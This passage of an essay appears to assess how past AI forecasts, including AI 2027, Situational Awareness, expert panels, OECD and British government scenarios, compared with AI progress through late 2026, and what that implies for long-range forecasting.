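In August 2026 AI Futures Project raised the grade to 70–90%, partly because it graded a different set of predictions. It dropped the older ones, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which had been among the worst misses, and the compute figures for late 2025. It also left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data. Focusing on recent predictions is reasonable, but the higher grade doesn't by itself show that events had caught up with the scenario.

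The largest numerical miss was public attention to AI, which showed no increase in the survey the project used to measure it. The team wondered if it had picked the wrong survey, since AI seemed to be a much bigger topic than a year earlier. It may well have, but a team that questions a measure only when the result is bad will grade itself too favorably. This is one reason to have graders who didn't write the scenario.

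The team was also wrong about China's response to AI. In the scenario, the Chinese government recognizes AI's importance in mid-2026, consolidates the country's AI projects and concentrates on getting computing power. The team saw no sign of this, though it did find Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones, close to the six months it had predicted. It also overestimated security. In the scenario, the leading company can protect itself against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees by mid-2026, but the team thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were not secure even against current AI agents.

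The measure that had scored worst, how much AI speeds up progress, then scored best. After METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had doubled, mostly because of AI, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest of their model's forecasts had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

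They changed their forecasts accordingly. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had put their median dates for the automated coder between November 2027 and January 2030. In November, all the authors expected that, unless someone deliberately slowed AI down, a more demanding milestone would be reached in 2027, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers.

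The 2025 story was closer on this point than the more elaborate model that followed it. But the five-month lead depends on METR's estimate, which has a wide range, and at the low end the lead would probably disappear.

### What outsiders concluded

An early outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that reality was about one month behind the scenario in September 2025. It checked the predictions for mid-2025, which it called the easiest to verify. These predictions were only a few months old, so a one-month delay was a large share of the time elapsed.

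*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) covers more. Its creator, who has no connection to the scenario's authors, split the story into 53 predictions and uses AI agents to gather evidence, but approves every change of status personally. In April 2026 the count was as follows:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

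The first three rows add up to 27, or 51% of the total. The share rises to 61% if the predictions that nobody can test yet are left out, and to 87% if the "emerging" ones are also excluded as undecided. A newspaper could report any of these figures as the scenario's success rate. The tracker also weights a prediction about a government contract the same as one about the speed of AI research.

The tracker found that most predictions about capability were late, whereas several about security and politics had come true early. Its main example of an early one is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. The tracker compares it with Agent-2, the AI model that the scenario places in early 2027, and concludes that this security threat arrived about a year early.

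FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compares the same model, Mythos, with a passage about Agent-1, which becomes a good hacker in late 2025 as a side effect of learning to program. By that measure, Mythos was a few months late. Both comparisons are reasonable. A long story contains so many details that a grader can often find one to match an event, and which detail the grader picks can determine whether the event looks early or late.

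FutureSearch's forecasters had contributed to the original timeline research for *AI 2027*, but expected slower progress than the scenario depicts. A year later, they found its parallels with real events unnerving. For example, the scenario has some people who care about AI safety pushed aside at the leading company in May 2027. In February 2026, the US defence secretary designated Anthropic, a company built around AI safety, a "supply chain risk" after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, though a judge blocked the decision. The motive resembles the one in the scenario, but the event is quite different, and the scenario's leading company is on good terms with the government at first.

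Despite these parallels, FutureSearch moved its median date for AI that outperforms the best programmers only from 2032 to 2031. It still expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government friction to cause delays. It also counted the lack of news from China as evidence against a major Chinese role.

### Two earlier scenarios

Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the scenario's technical predictions held up but most of its political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. Kokotajlo predicted that text-prediction programs would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and then agents working in groups. He also expected AI companies to earn enough by 2023 to recover the cost of training runs above $100 million,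 and described 2026 as the age of the AI assistant.

The scenario was less accurate on propaganda, which Kokotajlo has acknowledged was less effective than feared. Nardo argues that forecasters did well on capability because they took trend lines seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. Politics has few such trends to extrapolate. If politics now matters more to how AI turns out, as Nardo believes, then accurate forecasts made in 2021 are weaker evidence that a forecaster will be right about 2030.

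Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The essay argued that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and that the US government would then take charge. Its main checkable claims looked like this in late 2026:

| Claim | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models outpace college graduates by 2025–26 | Largely true on tests, less so in real jobs |
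| Computing power and algorithms each improve about threefold a year | Roughly borne out |
| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | Ahead of the prediction |
| AI revenue reaches a rate of $100 billion a year by 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic reached it together, though not separately |
| Open models fall far behind | Wrong |
| AI does an AI researcher's work by 2027 | Undecided |
| The US government starts its own AGI project by 2027–28 | Undecided |

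Aschenbrenner's mistaken forecast about open models affects the rest of his argument. He wanted American companies to guard their methods and models closely so that the United States could keep a durable lead. But by mid-2026, the best Chinese open-weight models were perhaps three to six months behind and far cheaper. If rivals can download something nearly as good within months, secrecy gives the United States only a temporary lead.

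A defender of the prediction could reply that the best models are still secret, and that a few months might be decisive during a take-off. In *AI 2027*, for example, a committee votes to continue because China is only two months behind. The prediction was wrong about open models in general, but it might still be right about the short period that mattered most to Aschenbrenner.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

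Fast scenarios get most of the scrutiny, but their critics made predictions too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by several groups, including the expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Todd is a member. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and six to 18 months would have been a better estimate for anything they promised in six.

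| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
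| Share of work tasks assisted by AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were more optimistic than most, so the typical forecaster missed by more. One reason for the misses was that AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one, but the faster trend continued.

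If the last row measures the same thing as the 3.35% of US work hours that AI assisted in 2024, use grew by 70% in a year, well above the 39% a year needed to reach even the economists' forecast for rapid progress. One year is too short to establish a trend, however, and the cautious side has been right about the wider economy so far. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

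### The Millennium Prize problems

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers were surveyed on when AI would solve an unsolved problem of that kind. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would do so by December 2027.

In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check every step. Independent mathematicians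 ran it through several checking programs, and it passed.

A 7% forecast for something that happens gets a Brier score of 1.73, where 2 is the worst possible. One such miss doesn't prove bad judgement, since someone who gives 7% to many unrelated events should expect about one in 14 to occur. It is more worrying that so many errors went the same way, but these errors aren't independent. A single unexpected improvement in mathematical reasoning would produce both the high FrontierMath scores and the proofs, so counting each as a separate failure would exaggerate how badly the forecasters did.

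Todd explains that solving hard problems with known answers seemed very different from having new insights, which was a reasonable belief in 2025. It is still unclear whether a similar gap protects other kinds of work, because few professions have anything like a proof checker.

### A plateau that has already ended

The OECD's "Progress Stalls" scenario, in which AI in 2030 is still roughly where it was in October 2025, has also proved wrong for programming and similar work. By November 2026, AI could finish tasks of this kind that take a person a work week, which was already within the range the OECD gave for 2030 if progress slowed rather than stalled.

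In the next OECD scenario, progress continues and AI can do tasks about a month long in 2030. A 40-hour horizon would have to double twice to reach 160 hours, roughly a month of work. That would take seven months at the recent rate, or 14 at METR's older one, so AI could reach 160 hours by early 2028 even if the recent acceleration ended.

These comparisons are partly unfair to the OECD, because time horizons cover only a few of its nine areas of capability. AI that still does badly at tasks calling for judgement could stop improving at them. The plateau was also a scenario rather than a forecast, and it was consistent with what people knew in October 2025.

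An organisation that still uses the OECD scenarios should keep the one in which progress plateaus, but assume more capable AI. Progress could still stop in 2027, at a much higher level, but a school planning its lessons would gain little from imagining that pupils in 2030 will use the AI of October 2025.

### What the British government changed

The Government Office for Science has already revised its scenarios. Its slowest 2023 scenario was "AI Disappoints". In its slowest 2026 scenario, "Slow Burn", AI still improves substantially until 2028. Measured time horizons rose enormously between the two sets.

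Scoring job losses separately from adoption also made room for Augmented Growth, a scenario in which people use AI heavily but mostly keep their jobs. Including it relaxed the earlier rule against largely benign futures. Departments can now ask how to get a good result as well as how to cope with a bad one.

AI capabilities repeatedly exceeded expectations over three years, so the scenario in which very advanced AI seemed fairly safe looks like the wrong one to have dropped.

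Raising the minimum was reasonable, but planners who revise their scenarios after a run of fast years may remove the slow ones just before they are needed. In early 2025 Todd gave too much weight to the old trend, and someone who learned only from that mistake could give it too little in 2027. Keeping one scenario in which progress stops soon, at whatever level AI has reached, would guard against this with little extra work.

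### Forecasts after 25 years

All these checks cover five years at most. The best evidence on longer periods is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, a 2023 paper by Philip Tetlock and colleagues. It uses forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. The experts estimated the chance of each event within five, 10 and 25 years, so the last forecasts came due in 2022.

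Tetlock and colleagues compared specialists in each subject with experts in other fields. The specialists were better at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to borders, even at short range. Accuracy also declined faster for borders than for nuclear weapons as the forecast period lengthened.

Small errors in estimating a yearly risk grow over long periods. Suppose one expert puts the risk that a country will break up at 1% a year and another puts it at 2%. Over five years, their estimates imply chances of 5% and 10%, which is a minor disagreement. Over 25 years, the chances are 22% and 40%, and a government might plan quite differently for each.

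The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. A forecaster who always predicted no change would usually have been right. AI is a harder case because predicting no change has worked very badly. Forecasting AI five years ahead may therefore be more like forecasting nuclear proliferation 25 years ahead than five.

The difference between forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons and forecasting changes to borders may still be a useful guide for AI. A country that wants nuclear weapons needs reactors or enrichment plants, which take years to build and which specialists know how to look for. AI developers similarly need chips, power and data centres, and forecasters who followed those inputs have done fairly well. Borders depend more on leaders, crises and revolts, as do several things that separate the best cases for 2030 from the worst, such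 as whether the United States and China reach an agreement and keep it.
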